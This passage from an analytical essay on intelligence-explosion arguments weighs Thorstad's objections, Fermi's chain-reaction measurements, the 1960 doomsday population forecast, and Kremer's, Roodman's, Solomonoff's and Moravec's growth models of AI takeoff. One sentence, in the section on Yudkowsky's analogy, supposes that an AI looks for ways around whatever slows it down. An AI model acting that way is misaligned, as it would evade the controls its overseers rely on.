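He based that case on computing, supposing that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of systems every 18 months. Thorstad reports that intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months. These numbers follow if the AI initially contributes as much effort as its human developers, and its contribution then grows with its intelligence while theirs stays constant. Without the humans, the equation is the one Yudkowsky wrote for chip researchers running on their own chips,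 and intelligence reaches infinity after 26 months.

Thorstad objects that the effort was never constant, since keeping chips on trend took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising, and that Bostrom's formula would not give even exponential growth. The chip figures alone don't support this. Chips doubled about 21 times between those years, at one doubling every two years, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more effort than the last. If the researchers had been programs whose combined ability doubled along with the chips, they would have finished each doubling in about 57 per cent of the time the previous one took. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his further claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

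Thorstad's objections to Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are stronger. Bostrom suggested that developers could streamline the first simulated brain, give a system more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad grants that these would help but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough for an explosion. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be enough, or that a system might improve itself rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Both suggestions describe an explosion, but Bostrom gave no evidence that either was likely.

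### What the objections can show

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He makes a claim about the burden of proof and then offers four reasons to expect growth to slow.

Good ideas become harder to find because the easiest are found first. For example, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than 40 drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that machines will face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems and not in the researchers. He is probably right, but progress still accelerates if research capacity grows faster than the problems get harder, which happens under full automation when r is above 1. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute, raised a similar objection to Thorstad's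 argument in the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper. Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns were not decisive and said he had listed them only as one reason for doubt.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, model mathematically when growth would accelerate. By default, they assume that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A commenter doubted that this would double the research, because each new human researcher brings different ideas and training, while copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies can retrain and have new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less and less talented ones. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would be stuck with that engineer's blind spots. The disagreement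 matters because if a doubled workforce does less than twice the research, r has to be further above 1 before progress accelerates.

Bottlenecks could limit an explosion more tightly. If programmers can eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but can't shorten the rest, the algorithm runs at most ten times as fast. Mines, factories and power supplies also take time to build. A permanent limit of this kind would rule out Bostrom's curve. But a tenfold speed-up of research would still fit five years of progress into six months, which is a fast takeoff by Chan and colleagues' definition. Another commenter on Harris's summary argued that developers can often substitute one input for another, such as by using more computing power to generate data when data run short. Where that works, the part that nobody can speed up gets smaller.

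Physical limits restrict the size of an intelligence explosion but don't rule one out. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chips can take only so much power before they overheat. Chalmers accepted from the start that such limits exist, but thought human brains were probably nowhere near them. To block AI++, a limit would have to take effect before machines were far beyond people, and Thorstad doesn't show that any would. A self-improvement loop that stopped early could also matter if people kept directing the research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that none of the sceptics' formal results bounds what this combination could achieve.

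Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to improve far more slowly than hardware. Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972. This is a good objection to anyone who infers an intelligence explosion directly from a hardware trend.

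The chess evidence is weaker as a measurement of intelligence, because the result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 extra points multiplying a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. If a rating rises linearly, those odds therefore grow exponentially. Chalmers had warned that his own argument could succeed on one scale and fail on a logarithmic version of it. The feedback loop depends on how much better a system gets at AI research, which chess ratings don't measure.

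### Who has to prove what

Thorstad uses these reasons to put the burden of proof on those who believe in an explosion, not to show that one is impossible. He considers the claim that growth will be hyperbolic and sustained extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability. Its defenders therefore need excellent evidence, not just an argument that such growth is possible or that nothing rules it out. Until they have that evidence, he thinks people should consider such growth unlikely.

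Some versions of the claim are more extraordinary than others. Thorstad disputes that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, and a hundredfold rise over 30 years requires growth of only about 17 per cent a year. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

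In the comments on another *Summary* of the paper, a reader asked why growth had to be sustained if a few days of it might end human control. The reply was that a short burst would be like population growth from 1800 to 2000, impressive but hardly a break in history. That is a reasonable defence of the word "singularity", but it doesn't address whether several years of AI progress could happen in six months.

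Chalmers wants opponents to say which obstacle will stop the process, and proponents to show that none will. Thorstad has met much of his share of this burden of proof by naming obstacles, though he doesn't show how soon any of them would take effect. He is also right that a remark about Turing and a misread trend in computing can't make an explosion likely, but this shows only that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't proved their case. To call an explosion improbable, Thorstad also needs his low prior, which he bases on how unusual such growth has been while people did the research.

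A commenter on Harris's summary asked what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion, would convince Thorstad. A record of successive gains would be a start. If AI systems designed ten generations of their own successors and each gain was about as large as the last, people could rule out gains that halve or shrink by a tenth each time. They might still be unable to tell constant gains from gains that shrink by a hundredth each time.

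## The nuclear chain reaction as a tested growth model

In the early 1940s, nuclear physicists faced a question much like the one Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the physicists needed to know whether each generation would be slightly larger or slightly smaller than the last. They measured the gain per generation to within half a per cent before anyone had built a device in which the reaction could run away.

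### Szilard's "if"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that people who expected to get power from atoms were "talking moonshine". His full remark, quoted in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), applied only to the means and knowledge then available. He had a good reason for it. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the splits released.

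Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had identified the year before, carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, the four could release eight, and a large enough lump would keep the reaction going without a machine to fire particles at it. Eighty doublings would produce about as many neutrons as there are atoms in a pound of uranium.

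Szilard didn't know of any such element. He suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. His 1934 patent application contained the idea of a critical mass, but it also relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. He had not yet heard that Otto Hahn, in Berlin, had just found that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Even after this discovery, Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent. Szilard and Walter Zinn settled part of the question in March 1939. In one afternoon at Columbia University, using a rented gram of radium, they found that splitting uranium gives off fast neutrons.

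*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses this history to warn against dismissing radical technologies as "nuts". The warning is fair when people dismiss an idea without giving a physical reason. But Szilard had shown only that a chain reaction was possible if a suitable element existed, and he spent five years looking for one in the wrong places. His reasoning would have been just as sound if uranium released no spare neutrons. Good's argument about machines that design machines is conditional in the same way, but it depends on the returns to research instead of on a suitable element.

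### The multiplication factor

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, says that the project's uranium work depended entirely on one number, the multiplication factor k. This is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. Some neutrons escape, some are absorbed by the graphite or by impurities, and some split another uranium nucleus. Starting from 100 neutrons, a k of 1.05 gives about 13,000 after 100 generations, while a k of 0.99 leaves about 37.

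Uranium atoms occasionally split by themselves, so a pile of uranium always has a small supply of fresh neutrons. When k is below 1, each of these starts a chain that dies out, and the number of neutrons in the pile levels off. It levels off at 10 times the supply per generation if k is 0.9, 100 times if k is 0.99 and 1,000 times if k is 0.999. If k is 1, the number keeps growing.

### Measuring k on piles too small to run away

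In July 1941 Fermi's group at Columbia built a graphite cube about eight feet on a side, with seven tons of uranium oxide spread through it. A cube that size leaked too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. But leakage depends on size and shape, and Fermi could calculate it, so he could work out k for an infinitely large pile of the same material. In the autumn he reported a value of about 0.87. By the end of the year, according to Smyth, physicists almost completely understood the theory, but nobody was certain that any real material would get k above 1.

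Most of the remaining work was chemical purification, because impurities absorb neutrons. Smyth reports that k was about 0.98 with the purer oxide that began arriving by May 1942 and that a test pile in July gave 1.007.

To find k, the physicists put a neutron source at the bottom of a test pile and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. They used indium foils, which become more radioactive the more neutrons hit them. For k close to 1, the calculation was

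$$k = 1 + L^2\left(\frac{2\pi^2}{a^2} - \frac{1}{b^2}\right)$$

Here a is the width of the pile, b is the height over which the neutron density falls by a factor of about 2.7, and L measures how far a neutron travels before being absorbed. One test pile had an effective width of 256.9 cm. If its uranium had produced exactly as many neutrons as the pile absorbed, b would have been 57.8 cm. The group measured 62.7 cm, so the uranium was producing a surplus. With L² at 712 cm², k was 1.032. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives 1.039 for the same design with better graphite, and 1.07 with uranium metal in place of the oxide.

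### Predicting the critical layer

In the autumn of 1942 the group, by then at the University of Chicago, began building Chicago Pile-1 by stacking graphite and uranium in a squash court. Each new layer reduced the share of neutrons that escaped, which raised the k of the pile as a whole. The group wanted to know in advance which layer would bring k to 1.

The neutron count at the centre, A, would climb towards infinity as the pile neared the size where the reaction sustains itself. That makes A awkward to extrapolate, so Fermi plotted R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius. In a material whose k would be exactly 1 in an infinite pile, A grows in proportion to R², so R²/A stays constant. In a better material, R²/A falls as the pile grows, and it reaches zero when the reaction can sustain itself.

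| Layers | Neutron count at the centre (A) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no limit | – |

Fermi's curve reached zero at about layer 56. A straight line through the values for layers 15 and 25 would have reached zero between layers 47 and 48. A line through layers 36 and 45 would have reached it at layer 53, and one through layers 51 and 54 at about layer 56. So even these crude forecasts improved as the pile grew, and the early ones erred in the safe direction, by predicting zero too soon. The raw counts were much more misleading. They roughly doubled between layers 29 and 36, and extending that trend would have predicted about 4,500 at layer 57 and no change in behaviour.

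The forecast made before construction was less accurate. Smyth says the pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the test piles had given values of k about 0.003 or 0.004 too low. That small error meant the group never needed to finish the full sphere it had planned. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the unexpectedly high k also changed the engineers' priorities among designs for larger reactors. Nobody was hurt, because the builders had installed neutron-absorbing cadmium strips well in advance and constantly checked the neutron count.

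Yudkowsky retells the events of 2 December in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), one of his posts in the debate with Hanson. The group removed all the strips but one and drew the last out in stages. Each time, the count rose and levelled off, and at one stage Fermi pointed in advance to where on the chart it would stop. In mid-afternoon he ordered the strip out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would not level off. It kept climbing until the group shut the pile down, 28 minutes after the reaction became self-sustaining.

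### Why it took minutes

With all the cadmium removed, k was about 1.0006, and Fermi reported that the intensity doubled roughly every minute. Yudkowsky gives two minutes for the first run. How fast a chain reaction grows depends on k and on the generation time, which is the average time between one generation of neutrons and the next. At a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations.

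Most of the neutrons from a splitting nucleus come out at once, but a few come out seconds later, as the fragments decay. These delayed neutrons make up well under 1 per cent of the total, but they largely determine the average time per generation. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a training text for reactor operators, gives an example in which a delayed share of 0.65 per cent lengthens the average generation from about 0.00005 seconds to 0.08 seconds. 1,155 generations take about a minute and a half at 0.08 seconds each, close to what Fermi saw, but would take about a twentieth of a second at 0.00005 seconds each.

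The delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while the chain depends on them to keep going. If k exceeds 1 by more than their share of all the neutrons, the prompt neutrons can sustain the chain by themselves and the operators have no time to react. The physicists knew this, and Smyth quotes a report on the delayed neutrons dated May 1942, more than six months before the pile ran. But they overestimated the delayed share, so their margin was thinner than they thought. They put the share at 1 per cent, and Smyth wrote that a pile with a k of 1.01 would be easy to control. With the correct share of 0.65 per cent, the prompt neutrons alone would give that pile a k of about 1.003.

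### What made the model reliable

Fermi's model was very abstract, reducing a structure of some 40,000 graphite bricks to one number. It still worked, for reasons that had little to do with its level of detail.

Neutrons are all alike, so counts taken at different times are comparable. The physicists could also measure k, the parameter that mattered, in piles below the threshold for a runaway reaction, and could check it again after every few layers. They could study the mechanism in isolation by comparing graphite with and without uranium, changing one material at a time, and sliding a single strip in and out. Once the pile was running, Fermi found that the main outside influence on k was changes in air pressure.

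These conditions dealt with most of the complaints critics make about takeoff models. The value of k included frictions such as leakage, impurities and absorption in the air, because each of them simply removes neutrons. Each neutron acts almost independently of the others, so growth in proportion to their number follows from the physics, and nobody had to choose the equation for convenience.

Even so, the test covered only a narrow range. The first run stopped at about half a watt, and a later one reached 200 watts. As Atomic Archive notes, the pile gave little guidance for a large reactor, whose cooling, shielding and controls would all lower k. When the first full-size production reactor started up at Hanford, Washington, in 1944, its reaction died away within about a day because xenon-135, a fission product, was absorbing neutrons. The model had omitted this friction, which nobody could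 have seen at half a watt. The engineers restarted the reactor by loading more uranium.

### Yudkowsky's analogy

Yudkowsky used the pile to argue that a cycle repeating the same step can have completely different outcomes on either side of a threshold, as with a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006. A builder who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been making a dangerous mistake. The extrapolation from layers 29 and 36 supports Yudkowsky's point. But growth one layer past the threshold was still slow enough to stop by hand, and a disaster would have required adding several more layers without measuring.

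Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) returns to Fermi's pile to describe three possible futures for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 and each improvement leads to less than one more. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up the economy gradually, roughly as Hanson expected. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 even counting only "prompt" improvements, which an AI can make without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that he wasn't arguing by analogy and didn't expect anyone to predict AI's critical point as exactly as Fermi had predicted the pile's.

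Readers of the 2008 post disagreed about whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was more like Fermi. One chose Hanson, citing his well-established theory and definite forecast. Another replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism and had confirmed its predictions by experiment, while Hanson was extrapolating roughly from a few historical events and Yudkowsky had no numbers either. The second reader was right, because in 2008 both men were closer to Szilard in 1933, with a mechanism that would work if a quantity nobody had measured turned out to be large enough.

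AI research now partly meets the condition of having something definite to count, since researchers can measure software efficiency. But discoveries are not interchangeable the way neutrons are. Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and that discoveries have no common unit. He suggested that progress might still look regular when averaged over many discoveries. That is possible, but he had no measurements of this regularity like those Fermi's group had made for neutrons.

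Researchers can also partly measure the parameter below the threshold, since they can estimate r, the returns to research effort, while people still do most of the research. Their estimates are far less precise than Fermi's. A worse problem is that the researchers themselves change when AI takes over the research, and no one has a formula to correct for that. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. In Fermi's case, the later test piles used the same kinds of uranium and graphite as Chicago Pile-1, so the main thing that changed with size was the leakage, which he could calculate.

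The loop in AI research is far from isolated. People did most of the work for nearly all of the record, and AI companies have added staff, chips and money while adding AI assistance, so any of these could explain a faster pace. Fermi's report describes a related problem. When k is just below 1, the count rises for a long time before it settles, so the pile at first appears to have crossed the threshold. Fermi could leave the control strip in place and wait to see whether the count settled, but AI companies keep changing other inputs while they track progress.

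The pile also differs mathematically from the models behind a fast takeoff. In the pile, k stays constant as the neutrons multiply, so growth above the threshold is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. In the takeoff models, doublings get shorter when r is above 1, and when r is below 1 a fully automated loop slows down but doesn't die out. Chicago Pile-1 is good evidence that a small change in a parameter can decide whether a process runs away, but it is no evidence for hyperbolic growth.

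Yudkowsky pointed out another difference: uranium bricks don't push the cadmium rod back out. An AI, or a company racing its rivals, looks for ways around whatever is slowing it down. He took this as a reason to borrow from economics instead of physics. The difference also means that a k measured one year may not hold the next.

An AI experiment closer to Fermi's would change one input and hold the others constant. In another post from the debate, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined making Intel's engineers work on computers from 1998, or giving them sealed ones from 2018, and asked how much chip progress would slow down or speed up. He couldn't answer because he didn't work at Intel. An AI company could now run a similar test by giving some of its research teams last year's models for a few months, and could repeat it with each new generation of models.

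## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in 2026

Nobody can run an experiment like that on the human population, so people who model its growth have to fit curves to past data. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, all from the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, and the paper's full title gives the date as Friday, 13 November.

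Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues guessed that humans might be different because they can communicate. A larger population could cooperate better against nature, and so grow faster. Their fitted formula was

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that dividing 179 billion by the number of years left gives nearly the same answer. The population therefore doubles whenever the time left halves. In the general growth equation, this is a p of about 2.

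The formula typically differed from the 24 population estimates by about 7 per cent. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the same equation and the evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the choice of an exact day was presumably a joke. The economist Michael Kremer took it as one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

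They also ran the formula backwards, which put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They blamed this on their assumption about communication, which makes little sense for the distant past. They were less cautious about the future. They argued that technology had kept up with population for over 100 generations and would do so for at least three more, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." They thought the solution was to halve the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

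### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

The table compares the formula's values with the real population, in billions. The real figures for 1960 and 1970 are World Bank data from FRED's *Population, Total for World*. Those for 1980 and 1990 come from Kremer, and the 2020 figure is United Nations data from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
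| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.68 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than forecast. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms notes that it was still above the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it fell below the forecast around 1993. The gap then widened quickly. For 1 July 2026, the formula gives about 480 billion people, while the UN projected 8.3 billion.

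The growth rate had started falling much earlier. It peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in 1963 and was below 1 per cent by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and more than 14 per cent in 2020. Anyone who checked only the size of the population in 1990 would have thought the forecast slightly too low, even though the acceleration it depended on had ended 27 years earlier.

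### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer gave the curve an economic explanation. Inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. So technology should improve at a rate proportional to the population.

The other half of the explanation comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, better technology fed more people and left each of them about as poor as before. Suppose that output on a fixed amount of land rises with the population P raised to a power α, which is less than 1 because extra workers add less and less. Kremer's two assumptions then give

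$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,P$$

where g is inventiveness per person. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. The growth rate rises in proportion to the population, as it did with chip speed in Yudkowsky's model of chip research.

Kremer compared population growth across 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, until it levelled off in the last few decades of that span.

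A curve can fit for the wrong reason, so Kremer also tested the mechanism. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster. By 1500 their technology ranked in order of land area, from the Old World down to Flinders Island, whose inhabitants had died out thousands of years before. Kremer put the chance of getting that order by luck at 1 in 120.

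This is better evidence than another curve, but the result could also reflect luck or regional differences in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. When Kremer adjusted the model to match the Old World's population density in 1500, its prediction for the Americas was less than a sixth of their estimated density.

### The link that broke

Kremer's simple equation assumes that the population grows as soon as technology allows. In a fuller version, the population takes time to adjust. As inventions come faster, births can't keep up, so income per person rises. Above a certain income, families begin to have fewer children. Kremer cites several possible reasons, including longer education and higher wages, which mean that parents give up more income for the time they spend raising a child.

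More output no longer led to more people, though more people could still have more ideas and more ideas could still raise output. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that the UN now puts fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. The UN (2024) projects that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. IBTimes UK notes that the birth rate is slightly under half its 1960 level, which is roughly what von Foerster and colleagues had asked for.

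So the formula did leave out a friction, though not one that people were debating in 1960, such as food or raw materials. Its close fit over nearly two thousand years was evidence, at most, that the loop had worked while families turned extra food into extra children, not that they would keep doing so.

Regional figures gave reason to doubt the forecast. In Kremer's data, Europe's population grew by 0.85 per cent a year from 1875 to 1900, 0.75 per cent from 1900 to 1925 and 0.37 per cent from 1925 to 1950, while world growth was speeding up. War and emigration explain part of the slowdown, but families in the richest countries were also having fewer children well before 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had used world totals partly to reduce the effect of local fluctuations and migration. That is sensible when fitting a curve, but it hid the regions where the mechanism was already failing.

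Kremer's own explanation came three decades after growth peaked, so it deserves less credit than a forecast would.

### Roodman's date for infinite output

Economic output can keep growing when births fall. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered output a better guide than population to how much a society can innovate. He estimated world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion, based on 4 million people living on $400 a year each. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion in the same dollars.

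Earlier modellers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated deviations from it as noise. Roodman built the randomness into the growth process, so that a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy to grow from in the next. In the median of his 10,000 simulated futures, output reached infinity in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. He put the chance that output would never reach infinity at 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>.

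That extremely small number accounts for random events and errors in the fitted parameters but, as Roodman says in a footnote, it assumes that the equation has the right form. The 1960 forecast's margin of five and a half years rested on the same assumption, and the forecast failed because the equation stopped applying.

Roodman also tested his model against history by fitting it to the data up to 1700 and simulating the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at about the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated the test with data up to later dates, output was again surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and it has been surprisingly low since 1990. Growth therefore seems to have jumped in the nineteenth century and slowed recently by more than the model's randomness would easily explain. On a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, the world economy would be growing at about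 8.5 per cent a year in 2026, but the actual rate is nearer 3 per cent.

In a newer version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), Roodman still gets a median of 2047. He contrasts this with the more common expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. He doesn't take the infinity literally, but concludes that the world economy may be less stable than standard growth theory suggests. In 2020 he thought it might plunge as well as soar.

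### Guesses about the ancient world

All these fits depend on population figures for periods with very few counts. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people. The four data sets in Kremer's paper range from 133 million to 300 million for about that time, so the 7 per cent error depended partly on which estimates the 1960 paper used. For 4000 BC, one of Kremer's sources has 7 million people and another has 86.5 million. His regression produces almost the same result with either data set. That is partly reassuring, but it also means that the ancient figures hardly affect the result, and that most of the evidence for a million-year pattern comes from the last few centuries.

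Some figures for ancient output are even less direct. Hanson (2000) used a series by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long had filled a long gap in the series by estimating income per person from population growth, based on the relationship observed between the two from about 1850 to 1950.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reported that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also found that a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbola, and that Kremer's model may not predict hyperbolic growth at all if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data.

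Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show whether growth was speeding up. But he said that the best data, from 1500 on, do show continuous acceleration, and that a model with separate periods of steady growth needs more parameters. Roodman commented on Garfinkel's essay that it had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. Roodman estimates a weaker relationship, in which doubling output raises the growth rate by a little under half, but output still reaches infinity at a finite date. He conceded that growth may have come in jumps. That wouldn't rule out another jump, such as the one to a much faster economy that Hanson forecasts.

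The evidence still shows that population growth was far slower before 1500 than after, and that it sped up for several centuries. Nobody knows the shape of the curve before 1500.

### Buying researchers instead of raising them

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in *1960* (2019) that AI could revive the old loop by turning money into researchers. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, developed the idea to examine whether the world economy might grow by more than 30 per cent a year by 2100. Tom Davidson argues that for 10,000 years, a society with more output could have more workers as well as more tools and better technology. Then birth rates fell, and higher output no longer led to more workers. If AI systems can do the same work as people, output can again buy more labour.

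The new link could also be much quicker than the old one. Raising and educating a researcher takes more than twenty years, while copying a program takes minutes once there are chips to run it on. Chip factories, however, take years to build.

Many economists are unconvinced, partly because income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Robert Solow, whose growth models assume that technology improves at a constant rate, joked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually pass any limit and quite another to say it will do so "before Christmas". Davidson answers in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that nobody should have expected growth to accelerate since 1880. If ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires a growing population, and accelerating growth requires higher output to lead to more people.

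Charles Jones, the economist most associated with that point about ideas, gave it a form that also shows what AI would have to achieve. Ord writes Jones's equation as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of A falls. In the fully automated software loop, A is efficiency and L rises in proportion to it, so the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β, which amounts to r being above 1.

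If everyone counts as a researcher, Kremer's rough figures for the modern economy, with technology improving by 2 per cent a year and population growing by 1 per cent, would imply an r of 2. But the number of professional researchers has grown much faster than the population, so the real value is probably lower. A value for the whole economy also may not hold for AI software.

Other economists, including Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly, have complained that growth models neglect energy and natural resources. When Roodman added resources that the economy uses up, his simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He hoped this was unrealistic, partly because the model doesn't let people change their behaviour in response.

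The long history of growth is therefore modest evidence for one part of the AI argument, that more researchers produce more ideas. It can't show that AI systems will adequately replace those researchers, since no economy in the data had AI.

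## Moore's law and the rising cost of better chips

Computer chips are a closer precedent for AI than populations are, because better chips run better design software, which helps engineers design even better chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 until well into the 2010s, a pattern known as Moore's law.

### Researchers running on their own chips

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen to this loop if machines could do the research. He imagined building a machine about as capable as a human scientist and copying it until there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. He reasoned that with twice as many researchers, computing would get cheaper twice as fast. He assumed its cost had been halving every four years, so it would then halve every two years.

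Ord gives a simplified version in which the researchers run on the chips they improve, as in Yudkowsky's model. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so the number of doublings reaches infinity after four years, like the machine generations in Chalmers's example.

Solomonoff's own version has two equations:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

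Here c is the size of the research community, counting the human community as 1, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. The constant A is set so that x doubles every four years when only humans do the research. As computing gets cheaper, a dollar buys more AI researchers, who make computing cheaper still.

If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and c reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. In the 11-year case, the community's first doubling takes 5.3 years, its second 2.8, and its third 1.4.

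Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop applying before then, though he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Its price had kept falling only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He admitted that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

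The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) added human engineers back in with *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so people adding knowledge at a steady pace produce ordinary Moore's law. In the version he considered most realistic, people keep that pace while computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed.

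The resulting curve looks like ordinary exponential growth for a long time. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, computers do 1 per cent of the work about 13 years before speed becomes infinite in the equation, 10 per cent of it less than seven years before, and half of it two years before. When computers do 10 per cent of the work, progress is only 11 per cent faster than it would be with people alone.

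Moravec worried that he had been too generous, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. If doubling the world's knowledge only quadruples its computing power, the equation still reaches infinity in a finite time, but if it only doubles computing power, growth is exponential. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, returned to the general growth equation and found that lowering the exponent p towards 1 delays the point at which it reaches infinity but doesn't remove it. At a p of 1.1, that point comes ten times as late as at a p of 2.

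It is therefore easy to write a model that predicts explosive growth. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even slightly increasing returns usually produce radical growth, and concluded that the main question is whether models that closely match reality also produce it.

### Four decades without acceleration

Computers have helped design chips for most of the history of Moore's law. Engineers were simulating circuits on computers in the 1970s, and later wrote programs that turned a description of what a chip should do into a detailed layout. By 2014, a chip held about three million times as many transistors as one from 1971, but the number still took about two years to double.

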